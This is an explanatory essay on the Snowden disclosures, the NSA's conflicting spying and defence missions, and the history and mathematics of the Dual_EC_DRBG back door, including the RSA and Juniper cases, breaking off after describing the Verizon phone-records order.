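# The Snowden disclosures, the loss of trust in intelligence agencies as guardians of cybersecurity, and what follows for AI risk work

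## Intelligence agencies as both spies and guardians of computer security

The Snowden disclosures were a series of press reports, beginning in June 2013, based on secret documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners. They showed that these agencies collected communications in bulk, gathering whole streams of records, mostly about people under no suspicion, to search later. They also showed that the agencies worked to weaken the encryption that everyone else relied on. This second revelation did a separate kind of damage, because the NSA is also responsible for protecting American computer systems, and engineers around the world had followed standards it helped write. The NSA's role in security now extends to artificial intelligence, as its director uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which AI models need government scrutiny.

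Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, employed by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and had earlier worked for the CIA. In May 2013 he left for Hong Kong with a large number of classified files, which he gave to a few journalists, including Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. The Guardian published the first story on 5 June, about a court order for the telephone records of Verizon's customers, and reports on other programmes followed within days. On 9 June he let the newspaper name him as its source. By the end of the month, American prosecutors had charged him under the Espionage Act and he had flown to Moscow. He has lived in Russia since then.

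### Two missions in one agency

The NSA, which President Truman set up in 1952, is part of the Department of Defense and has two missions. The first is signals intelligence, which means spying by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The second, which the agency used to call information assurance, is to keep foreign adversaries out of systems that hold sensitive or classified national security information. The NSA has described these as "two inextricably connected missions". Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) also has both roles. The Intelligence Services Act of 1994 gives it the power to intercept signals and the job of advising the government on how to protect its own information.

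For decades, the agencies' two roles rarely conflicted. Greer (2010) writes that for most of its history the NSA spied in a foreign arena and did its protective work in a separate, domestic one. Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us*, makes the same point with two cipher machines of the Second World War, the German Enigma and the American SIGABA, which were rather similar in design. The Allies captured and broke Enigma while they guarded SIGABA, and nothing the codebreakers learned about Enigma exposed American messages.

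That separation ended when everyone began to buy the same products. A foreign army may run Windows, and so does much of the US government. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, but the repair will also protect the enemy, because nobody has found a way to send it only to one's own side. The agency can instead keep quiet and go on reading the enemy's files, but this leaves American hospitals and government departments vulnerable to the same flaw.

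The President's Review Group, a panel of five that Barack Obama appointed after the leaks, explained in its December 2013 report why the conflict between spying and defence was new. When the army had its own equipment, it could secretly order its own people to fix a weakness, and the spies lost nothing. Civilian systems have no chain of command, so a defender has to tell many owners what to repair, and adversaries read the same notices. The panel also observed that NSA staff who have found a way into a device may be reluctant to see it patched. A successful interception produces a report that senior managers can read, it added, whereas successful defence mostly means that nothing happens. Several experts had told the panel they doubted that the NSA was committed to defence at all. The panel recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency within the Department of Defense.

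There is a respectable case for keeping the two missions together. People who break into systems learn how to defend them, as the panel itself conceded. In FCW's *Official* (2016), the NSA official Curtis Dukes said that the agency's real difficulty had been too little sharing between the missions, which it was by then merging more closely. But Dukes was talking about the NSA's competence, while the panel was worried about its motives. Outsiders can judge the agency's competence from the quality of its advice. Its motives would show mainly in the flaws it found and did not report, which outsiders never see.

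### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's answer to this dilemma is called "nobody but us", or NOBUS. According to Buchanan, the United States tries to block every form of interception that others could manage, and keeps for itself those so difficult, expensive or dependent on location that only it can use them. A capability can qualify even if adversaries know it exists, as long as they cannot match it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, applied the idea to software flaws. He said the agency has no legal or ethical duty to try to get a flaw patched if exploiting it takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement.

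The best illustration of Hayden's point is a theoretical attack on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a procedure that much of the internet's encryption depends on. It lets two computers agree on a secret key with the help of a very large prime number. Many systems reuse the same few primes, and most of the work of an attack goes into cracking the prime, after which individual messages take little further work to decrypt. According to one estimate that Buchanan reports, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack about one such prime a year. Cracking the first prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels that companies use for remote work, and cracking a second would open around a fifth of encrypted web traffic. The NSA, with a budget above $10 billion, could certainly have afforded to do this. Nobody outside the agency knows whether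 it did, although two of the researchers who studied the weakness think this is the best explanation of the agency's known abilities.

Advantages of this sort are hard to copy, as are those of geography and commerce. Most of the large transatlantic cables pass through Britain, and American companies, which must obey American courts, store much of the world's email. A software flaw is a much weaker basis for the doctrine, because anyone who looks in the same place may find it. The NSA would have to estimate how likely its rivals are to find a flaw without knowing what they have already found.

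Even a correct estimate would not be enough, because a rival can also steal the knowledge. For a reported five years, the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows without telling Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the tool and published it. Microsoft had already issued a patch, probably after a tip from the NSA, but hackers still used the flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of unpatched computers and forced shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service. Hayden's test covers who else could exploit a weakness, but not whether the agency can keep its own tools secure, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue.

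How much intelligence agencies would lose by reporting more flaws is also debatable. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) cites a talk by Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, who said that attacks on big corporate networks rarely need a flaw unknown to the software's maker, because attackers can usually get in with stolen passwords and patience. If Joyce was right, the agency would lose less by disclosing flaws than its defenders suppose. But his remark was about ordinary corporate networks. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five unknown flaws by Buchanan's count, and a stock of undisclosed flaws probably still matters for targets of that kind.

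### The civilian standards body

The NSA's security advice reaches most people only indirectly, and usually without their noticing, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency within the Department of Commerce that writes the cryptographic standards for federal computer systems outside national security. NIST's influence extends well beyond those systems. For example, it published the Data Encryption Standard for government use in 1977, and the American financial industry adopted it as its own standard in 1981 (NIST 2016). Companies that sell worldwide build NIST's standards into their products, so a weakness in one standard can affect users in many countries.

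Congress wanted a civilian body in this position. According to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by the privacy campaign group EPIC, a 1984 directive from President Reagan gave the NSA control over government systems with "sensitive but unclassified" information, and a second directive extended the agency's authority to systems outside government. The 1987 act reversed this and limited the NSA's civilian role to technical assistance. Two years later, the NSA and NIST signed a memorandum on how they would work together. In testimony, Congress's auditors asked whether the memorandum was subverting the responsibilities the law had just given NIST (GAO, 1989).

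The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section currently requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it develops standards. The stated purposes are to avoid duplicated effort and to keep civilian standards complementary to those for national security systems. A neighbouring section reserves at least one seat for the NSA on the board that advises NIST on security.

NIST must by law consult the NSA, but it maintains that the final decision on every standard is its own. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards Statement* (2013), issued three months after the first leaks, gave the statute and the NSA's "recognized expertise" as the two reasons for the NSA's part in the work. The second reason matters more, because an agency with few cryptographers will find it hard to say no to one with a great many. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's process in 2014 reached much the same view.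 Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported their finding that NIST ignored warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG because it trusted the NSA too much. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that allowed a back door, a hidden way past a system's protection known to whoever placed it.

### The surveillance laws in outline

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the government had spied on Americans because of their politics. Under FISA, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone inside the United States is acting for a foreign power before wiretapping them for intelligence purposes.

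The judge sits on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the same act created. Its eleven members are federal district judges who serve staggered seven-year terms. They work mostly in secret, and in 2013 they heard only from the government's lawyers, with rare exceptions.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the government ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over records relevant to an investigation. The NSA used it to collect Americans' telephone metadata in bulk. The metadata showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

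Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The FISA court reviews the general rules for choosing targets and handling the results, and the NSA picks the targets. The NSA also collects the messages that Americans send to those targets.

### Threats, audiences and legitimacy

The political theory of how democracies come to grant such powers is called securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Georgieva (2015), in *Contesting the State Securitization of Cyberspace*, summarises it as the presentation of an issue as an existential threat that requires emergency measures. A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that the survival of something people value is under threat. If the audience accepts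 the claim, the speaker may take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed; otherwise, the attempt at securitization has failed. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were real, for example, and the theory concerns what officials could do afterwards by invoking them.

Terrorism after 2001 fits the pattern closely. The speakers were the president and his officials, the audience was Congress and a frightened public, and the measures Georgieva lists include wider surveillance, the Guantánamo prison and the secret transfer of prisoners between countries. Cyber threats fit more loosely. The fear predates 2001. A National Academy of Sciences report warned in 1991 that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. Two decades later the Pentagon was calling cyberspace a domain of military operations like land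 or sea, and the Department of Homeland Security was warning of attacks on services that millions of people use every day. The exceptional measure is harder to identify, since much of what followed was strategy papers and new offices. The speaker's position is also odd, because an agency that keeps software flaws for its own use contributes to the danger it warns the public about.

Snowden's leak can be read in the same terms. Georgieva treats him as a rival speaker who described surveillance itself as the threat. Moghior (2025), in *Cyber-Securitization in Light of the Snowden Revelations*, finds that the revelations were in turn presented as a danger to security.

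The theory depends on the audience's acceptance, which is hard to define when the measure is secret. Congress passed the Patriot Act in public, so an audience did accept a threat and a law. But it did not thereby accept that "relevant" records could mean everybody's telephone records, an interpretation the surveillance court adopted in classified orders. A defender of the agencies can reply, with some weight, that a smaller audience of the court's judges and the congressional intelligence committees consented on the public's behalf. Critics pointed out that the court granted more than 99 percent of applications, but its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained that this figure left out the many that the government altered or withdrew when a judge seemed likely to refuse, and the Review Group believed him. Still, the judges had heard only the government's side. And consent by proxy seems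 to require that the people represented can find out roughly what their proxies agreed to, and can replace them if they dislike it.

The NSA has a good reason to hide its targets and techniques. In documents that Buchanan quotes, it has warned its staff that an adversary who merely learns which codes the agency can break will be able to avoid them. But this is a poor reason to hide the rules the agency operates under, since voters could have debated whether the NSA may hold everyone's call records without learning which numbers its analysts looked up. Rules and techniques are harder to separate for encryption, because a government that admitted to weakening public standards would drive users to other standards at once. Informed consent to that practice may therefore be impossible even in principle.

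The secrecy put legitimacy at risk. Legitimacy can mean that people accept an institution's authority as rightful, which a survey can measure, or that they have good grounds for accepting it, which a survey can't settle. People may trust an agency without good grounds, or distrust it despite them. A programme that nobody has heard of doesn't reduce trust in an agency, however bad the programme is. Conversely, the Review Group judged the NSA's internal compliance programme independent and professional, but still proposed moving part of its work to an outside board because the public might suspect any internal watchdog of bending to the agency's leadership.

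Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer, in *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity*, are suspicious of remedies like this one. They argue that oversight often exists in symbiosis with the state's secret violence and helps to make it respectable, so it can lead people to trust an agency without giving them good reason to. That goes too far as a verdict on all oversight, and the same editors credit courts in the United States and Europe with an important part in reshaping the law. But it is fair to ask whether any particular overseer changed what the agency did or only what people thought of it.

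## How the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator came to carry a back door

NIST had some reason to trust the NSA's cryptographers because of their work in the 1970s on the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM designed DES and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, which asked the NSA for advice. The cipher relies on eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The NSA worked on these tables with IBM. Neither would explain how they had chosen the entries, and outside cryptographers suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

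By the early 1990s, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had published a new method of attack, which compares how pairs of slightly different messages encrypt. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed that his team had known the method twenty years earlier. They had built the S-boxes to withstand it and, after discussions with the NSA, had kept it secret. However, according to a declassified NSA history, the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying keys one after another.

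The NSA had strengthened DES against clever attacks that a rival might discover, but weakened it against brute-force attacks, which few besides the NSA could then afford. The S-boxes nevertheless gave people a precedent for accepting unexplained constants from the agency, such as those that later came with Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

An encryption key is a random number that an eavesdropper must not be able to guess. Computers have little true randomness, so they gather a small amount from physical events and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator stores an internal number called its state. Each time a program needs random bits, the generator computes them from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. The steps are fixed and public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

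Some of the output inevitably becomes public. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the server sends it an unencrypted random number, called a "nonce", that makes each connection different. The server may then draw its secret key from the same generator. An eavesdropper who can work back from the nonce to the generator's state can then compute the key without attacking the cipher. A good generator must therefore make it infeasible to recover the state from an output.

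### The algorithm and the attack

Most generators use a cipher or a similar scrambling function. Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points (x, y) whose coordinates satisfy an equation modulo a large prime. Two points can be added to get a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it repeatedly, so 3Q is Q + Q + Q. A computer can do this quickly even when the multiplier has nearly eighty digits. Finding the multiplier from Q and the product is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on a well-chosen curve.

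The standard supplies a curve and two points on it, P and Q. Writing x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, the generator starts from its state s and does the following:

1. It computes r = x(sP).
2. It outputs x(rQ) with the top 16 bits removed.
3. It sets the next state to x(rP).

On P-256, the curve that matters most in practice, a coordinate is 32 bytes long and each round yields 30 bytes of output.

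Because of the way the curve is built, some number d satisfies P = dQ. A user who finds P and Q in the standard cannot work out d without solving a discrete logarithm, but whoever made the points could have chosen d first and computed P as dQ. If that person sees an output and recovers the point it came from, R = rQ, they can multiply R by d. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, dR = d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP, and the x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state.

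Recovering R takes a short search, because the output lacks 16 bits of the x-coordinate. The attacker tries all 2^16 (65,536) ways of filling them in. About half the candidates are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves about 2^15. Each of these belongs to two mirror-image points, and the attacker can use either, because multiplying them by d gives points with the same x-coordinate. The attacker multiplies one point from each pair by d to get a possible next state, uses that state to predict the next output, and keeps the state whose prediction matches the actual output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues report in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014) that optimised code completed this search in about 3.7 seconds on a single processor core.

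A toy curve shows the whole procedure. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, which has 19 points if one counts the "point at infinity" that plays the part of zero. Let Q = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The multiples from 10Q to 18Q are mirror images of these, in reverse order. For example, 10Q is (7, 11) and 16Q is (10, 11). The sequence reaches zero at 19Q and then starts again.

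The designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes Q together with P = 3Q = (10, 6). A user's generator starts in state s = 2. It computes sP = 6Q = (16, 13), so r = 16. It then computes rQ = 16Q = (10, 11) and outputs 10. For the next state it computes rP = 48Q, which equals 10Q because 48 = 2 × 19 + 10. That point is (7, 11), so the new state is 7.

The designer sees only the output, 10. Two points have that x-coordinate, (10, 6) and (10, 11). Multiplying the first by 3 gives 9Q = (7, 6), and multiplying the second by 3 gives 10Q = (7, 11). Either way x = 7, which is the user's new state. The designer can now run the generator forward. Since 7P = 21Q = 2Q = (6, 3), r = 6 and the next output is x(6Q) = 16, which matches the output of the user's machine.

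The example leaves out the truncation, and its curve is so small that anyone could find d by trying all 18 possibilities. On P-256 there are roughly 2^256 possibilities, too many for anyone who doesn't already hold d to find it this way.

A simple way for a designer to avoid suspicion is to put a published text or number through a hash function (a public procedure that scrambles its input irreversibly) and use the result to pick Q. The designer would not know the multiplier for a point chosen this way. Dual_EC_DRBG's designers published no such derivation.

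### From draft to standard

The generator first appeared in the work of an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that wrote standards for banks. According to *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, a set of slides from December 2013 by the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, the committee's work on random numbers began around 1998 and became mainly a US government effort, and P and Q came from the generator's designers at the NSA. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the fullest history of the affair, notes that none of the documents NIST published at the time named the agency as the source.

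The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, before NIST had finished its work on the design. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved an ISO draft standard that did not include the generator. The United States objected to the "whole document" and submitted a 153-page replacement, based on the ANSI draft, that included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had privately called its push for the standard "a challenge in finesse".

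In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where the constant Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who has that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that Q could instead be generated in a way that left no such key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood why this mattered. His notes on an internal draft suggest why he missed it: beside a passage on the generator's security he had written "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

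In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curves, filed a provisional patent application that described the back door. The application covered ways of using it, for instance to give law enforcement access to encrypted web traffic, and ways of closing it. That spring the US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense to see whether it should stay secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization published a later version in full in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed until the end of 2013. Brown has said that he wanted the possibility to be on public record, "at first quietly", and had expected publicity to make the committee withdraw the default points.

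The ANSI committee also discussed the problem in 2005, after the Microsoft cryptographer Niels Ferguson raised it. The NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification, but did not object to other users generating their own points. Kelsey wrote in his slides that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". NIST added an appendix that explained how to generate new points but advised against it, and another paragraph required the original points in any product seeking certification. Vendors that wanted to sell to the federal government therefore had no practical use for new points, and as far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used that option.

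A second warning came from mathematicians who were not looking for a back door. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, in Norway, sent NIST a paper showing that the output was biased, meaning that some bit strings turned up more often than others. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved his result in May and called the generator insecure. The bias arises because the algorithm removes so few bits from each x-coordinate that some outputs can be completed to a valid x-coordinate in slightly more ways than others, which makes them slightly more common. Gjøsteen thought the practical effect was modest. The obvious remedy was to remove many more bits, which would also have closed the back door, because each extra missing bit doubles the attacker's search. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias. Gjøsteen had missed the February deadline for comments, though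 NIST acted on other comments that arrived late.

NIST revised the algorithm in March 2007 in a way that happened to help an attacker. The standard lets a program mix "additional input", such as the time of day, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, the generator kept r as its state after producing its output, and the next request mixed the additional input into r before multiplying by P. An attacker who had used the back door knew rP but not r, so even a correct guess at the input didn't help. The 2007 version added the third step in the list above, which replaces r with x(rP) at the end of each request. The attacker knows x(rP) and so needs to guess only the additional input, which is often possible.

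The official reason for the change was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues reply that mixing in fresh input straight after each output would have done this better and more efficiently, without restoring the back door. They are right about the alternative, but committees often choose clumsy fixes, and the public record does not show who proposed this one.

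The wider profession heard of the problem in August 2007, when Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at the annual Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. They showed that whoever had chosen the points could predict all later output from about 32 bytes. They stated on a slide that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a back door. After Bruce Schneier urged readers of Wired to avoid the generator, NIST wrote to him that it was keeping the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the design allows someone to have the secret numbers without leaving any evidence of it.

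### RSA and the $10 million contract

By the end of 2007 most cryptographers assumed that no one would use the generator. It was at least a hundred times slower than its rivals, its output was biased, and they now knew about the possible trapdoor. Yet companies had put it in dozens of certified products. Most important, RSA Security, one of the best-known firms in the business, had made it the default in BSAFE, an encryption library that other companies built into their own software. RSA had done so in 2004, before NIST had issued a draft.

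In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the preferred method in BSAFE. RSA categorically denied having made a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products. It said it had chosen the algorithm when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening security, and had relied on NIST's guidance after 2007. The denial covered RSA's knowledge and intentions but not whether the NSA had paid it, so both accounts could be true if the NSA paid to make the generator the default and RSA did not ask why.

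RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, added at the company's conference in February 2014 that its customers for encryption tools were increasingly the federal government and firms that sold to it, and that the default helped to meet certification requirements. That explains why BSAFE offered the generator, but the cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog, in posts collected with *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, that it doesn't explain why the generator was the default. A customer who needed Dual_EC_DRBG could have switched it on, and everyone else would have had a faster library.

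### What it would cost to read web traffic

Shumow and Ferguson had attacked the generator on its own. Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, argued in a talk in May 2014 that real systems were much harder to attack. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover real data, and that no one had done it. But Checkoway and colleagues had done it in a paper they circulated that April.

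The team studied TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, in four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. Nobody outside the NSA could use the real back door, so the researchers replaced the official Q in each library with their own, for which they knew d. For the Microsoft and RSA products, this meant taking apart the compiled code. They then recorded connections to a server running the altered library and tried to decrypt them.

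The amount of computation an attack needed depended on how many consecutive bytes of output a server revealed. A TLS server sends 28 random bytes at the start of a connection and usually a session number of up to 32 bytes as well. If an attacker had only the 28 bytes, four bytes of the x-coordinate were missing instead of two, and the search grew from 2^16 candidates to 2^32. The table gives the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

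| Library and circumstances | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using an earlier connection | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using a single connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the clock to guess | 0.02 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), clock and process number to guess | 83 minutes |

BSAFE for C was cheap to attack because it sent the session number and the random bytes as one unbroken run of 60 bytes, which always contained a complete block of the generator's output. OpenSSL was the only library that used additional input, and each further unknown bit of that input doubled the time an attack took. Most of the attacks used electricity costing between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. The attacker only had to listen, and could work from recordings made years before. With certain types of signature, breaking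 one connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

The same work also showed that the back door could easily fail. OpenSSL's certified version had a bug that shut the generator down on startup, so perhaps nobody had ever used it there, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack it. SChannel did not use Dual_EC_DRBG unless an administrator selected it. When Checkoway and colleagues scanned the internet for the Java version of BSAFE, which by default marks its connections with a recognisable string, they found it on only 386 of 8 million web servers. The scan could not detect software that lacked the mark, and it did not cover equipment on ports other than the standard web port. Still, the back door seems to have given access to users of particular products, with very little computation, rather than to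 the web as a whole.

Extended Random, a proposed addition to TLS, would have made the back door even easier to exploit. Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, a consultant, wrote the proposal in 2008. Each side would send a longer random number unencrypted, on the stated rationale that the public number should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues found no threat that the extra length would counter. The longer number does no harm with a sound generator, but with Dual_EC_DRBG it gives the attacker a complete block of output and reduces the work by a factor of about 65,000. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal, but the 2014 team found disabled code for it in the Java version of BSAFE.

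It was still unclear whether RSA had ever shipped Extended Random switched on. In 2017 David Benjamin, an engineer working on the next version of TLS, reported that some ordinary Canon office printers could not handle the new protocol. The printers used BSAFE with Extended Random active, and Extended Random clashed with a newer feature that had the same identifying number. Green takes this as confirmation that commercial versions of BSAFE had carried Extended Random into products with no special government use. He is more careful about motive, at least in the case of Rescorla, who was not told the NSA's reasons.

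### Juniper and the replaced constant

The worst known consequence came from constants other than the NSA's own. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American network equipment maker, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government departments used these devices to run virtual private networks. One of the two flaws Juniper disclosed allowed a knowledgeable attacker to decrypt the traffic.

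In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), which updates their 2016 paper, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what had happened from dozens of old ScreenOS releases. Juniper had added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS in 2008, with its own Q in place of the NSA's. Juniper believed it had also taken a sensible precaution, because the output was supposed to pass through a second, older generator before anyone saw it, which would have hidden the raw numbers that the attack requires.

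A programming error defeated the precaution. The second generator ran in a loop that stopped when a counter passed 31. The routine that called Dual_EC_DRBG used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran and the device sent out raw Dual_EC_DRBG output. The 2008 release also lengthened the nonces in the connection procedure from 20 bytes, which would have been too few for the attack, to 32, which always included a full block of output. Another change made the device prepare nonces in advance, so it usually generated a connection's public nonce before its secret number. As a result, a spy could often break a connection without seeing any other.

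In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder had to change little else besides the expected answer in a self-test. Juniper's official releases contained the new point until December 2015, and whoever chose it could presumably read the traffic. The output looked as random as before to everyone else. Even the certification laboratory had failed to notice that the second generator never ran.

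To test their account, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted connections in three configurations, using only each connection's own traffic. Juniper's first repair was to restore its old Q. It agreed to remove the generator only after the press covered the team's results. Juniper has never explained how it generated that Q or why it chose Dual_EC_DRBG, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone was already eavesdropping between 2008 and 2012.

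The Juniper case is awkward for the "nobody but us" doctrine. Dual_EC_DRBG easily passes Hayden's test, because no one has the computing power to find d from the published points. But the intruder at Juniper did not need to find d. Juniper's product already used Dual_EC_DRBG, so it was enough to replace one of the points with another. Putting a comparable back door into a secure random number generator would have required far more rewriting and carried a far greater risk of discovery.

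### Was it deliberate?

No one disputes the mathematics showing that the design permits a back door. There is little doubt that the NSA supplied the points. The claim that the agency kept d, and promoted the generator for that reason, is an inference from documents and behaviour.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica used documents from Snowden to describe a secret NSA effort to undermine commercial encryption, part of a programme code-named BULLRUN. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the fatal weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. This could only mean Dual_EC_DRBG, although *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) recounts that the newspaper did not name it until several days later. The published extracts were more general, and referred to influencing "policies, standards and specification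 for commercial public key technologies". The specific charge therefore rests on the reporters' reading of the memos, which outsiders cannot check.

The agency's behaviour is the stronger evidence, because most of it is on record from other sources. The NSA supplied points that could hide a key. It told Johnson not to discuss a method that would have ruled out a hidden key, and it kept its own points in the standard after the committee had learned of the danger. If Reuters is right, it also paid to have the generator switched on by default. Each of these actions might have an ordinary explanation, but together they are hard to explain unless the agency wanted people to use its particular points.

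The best innocent account is the one George gave in 2014. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use and asked NIST to include it on the understanding that nobody else would use it, "because it looks ugly, it's really slow". He said others could use whatever parameters they liked. His account is consistent with the agency's request that existing devices should qualify for certification, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that certified products had to use the NSA's points, and harder still with a payment to make an ugly, slow algorithm the default in a commercial library.

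Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, came closest to giving an official reply in the February 2015 issue of the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*. He called the agency's failure to drop the generator after 2007 "regrettable" and conceded that the cost of replacing it in defence systems did not justify continuing to support it. But he defended the original decision, writing that Dual_EC_DRBG was only one of four generators in the standard, that only certain defence applications had to use the NSA's points, and that researchers had openly studied concerns about a trapdoor in 2007.

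Green responds to each point. RSA had made the generator a default regardless of what the standard required. The certification tests used the NSA's points. The open study in 2007 came at least two years after the closed committee had heard of the problem, and BSAFE was already shipping during that time. In *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, the mathematician Peter Woit (2015) noticed a larger omission. Wertheimer did not answer the factual question of whether the NSA chose P and Q by the method that leaves a back door. Woit adds that the agency had refused to help NIST find out. According to *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*, an NSA spokesperson later said that Wertheimer had retired before submitting the article, so he may not have been speaking for the agency.

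If the NSA was innocent, it might have found that hard to prove. If its staff had picked a random multiplier, computed Q and destroyed the multiplier, they would have no evidence that they had done so. But the agency could at least have said so, and as far as anyone knows it never has. Anyone who obtained d could easily prove the agency's guilt by multiplying Q by d and showing that the result is P, but nobody has published such a number.

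NIST, by contrast, was careless with a warning it had in writing, but nothing in the record suggests that it knew what the warning meant. In September 2013 it advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, which it later withdrew, and said that it would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard. Kelsey's candour supports that claim. His emails and notes show that he lacked expertise in this branch of mathematics and relied on colleagues at the NSA, and he conceded in his slides that the leaks put the old discussions "in an entirely new light".

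The NSA very likely designed the generator with a back door and kept the key. Kostyuk and Landau find "strong reason to believe" that it knew the relation between the points. The evidence for a wider plan is weaker. The 2007 revision, Extended Random and Juniper's longer nonces all made the back door easier to use. Green argues from this pattern of unlikely coincidences, though he admits that absolute proof is never available in these matters. An NSA employee co-wrote Extended Random, which links it directly to the agency. For the 2007 revision, the only evidence is that it benefited an attacker, and as far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made its changes.

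## What the documents of 2013 showed about bulk collection and encryption

The documents that drew attention back to Dual_EC_DRBG came out in September 2013. In the three months before, newspapers had mostly published material on collection, and they published more of it until the end of the year. The collection programmes differed in where the agencies got their data and which law they relied on, and early coverage often confused them.

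| Programme | Where the data came from | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | American telephone companies | Section 215 of the Patriot Act |
| PRISM | American internet companies | Section 702 |
| Upstream | Cables and switches of American telecommunications companies | Section 702 |
| Tempora | Fibre-optic cables passing through Britain | Ministerial warrants under a British act of 2000 |
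| MUSCULAR | Links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, outside the United States | Executive Order 12333, a presidential order of 1981 |

### The Verizon order

The first story was based on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Secondary Order* of 25 April 2013. Judge Roger Vinson directed Verizon to send the NSA daily copies, until 19 July, of all its records of calls within the United States, including local calls, and between the United States and abroad. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and length of the call, and codes that identified the handset and the SIM card. It did not give the customer's name or anything the callers said. Verizon could tell almost nobody about the order except its lawyers and the staff who had to carry it out.

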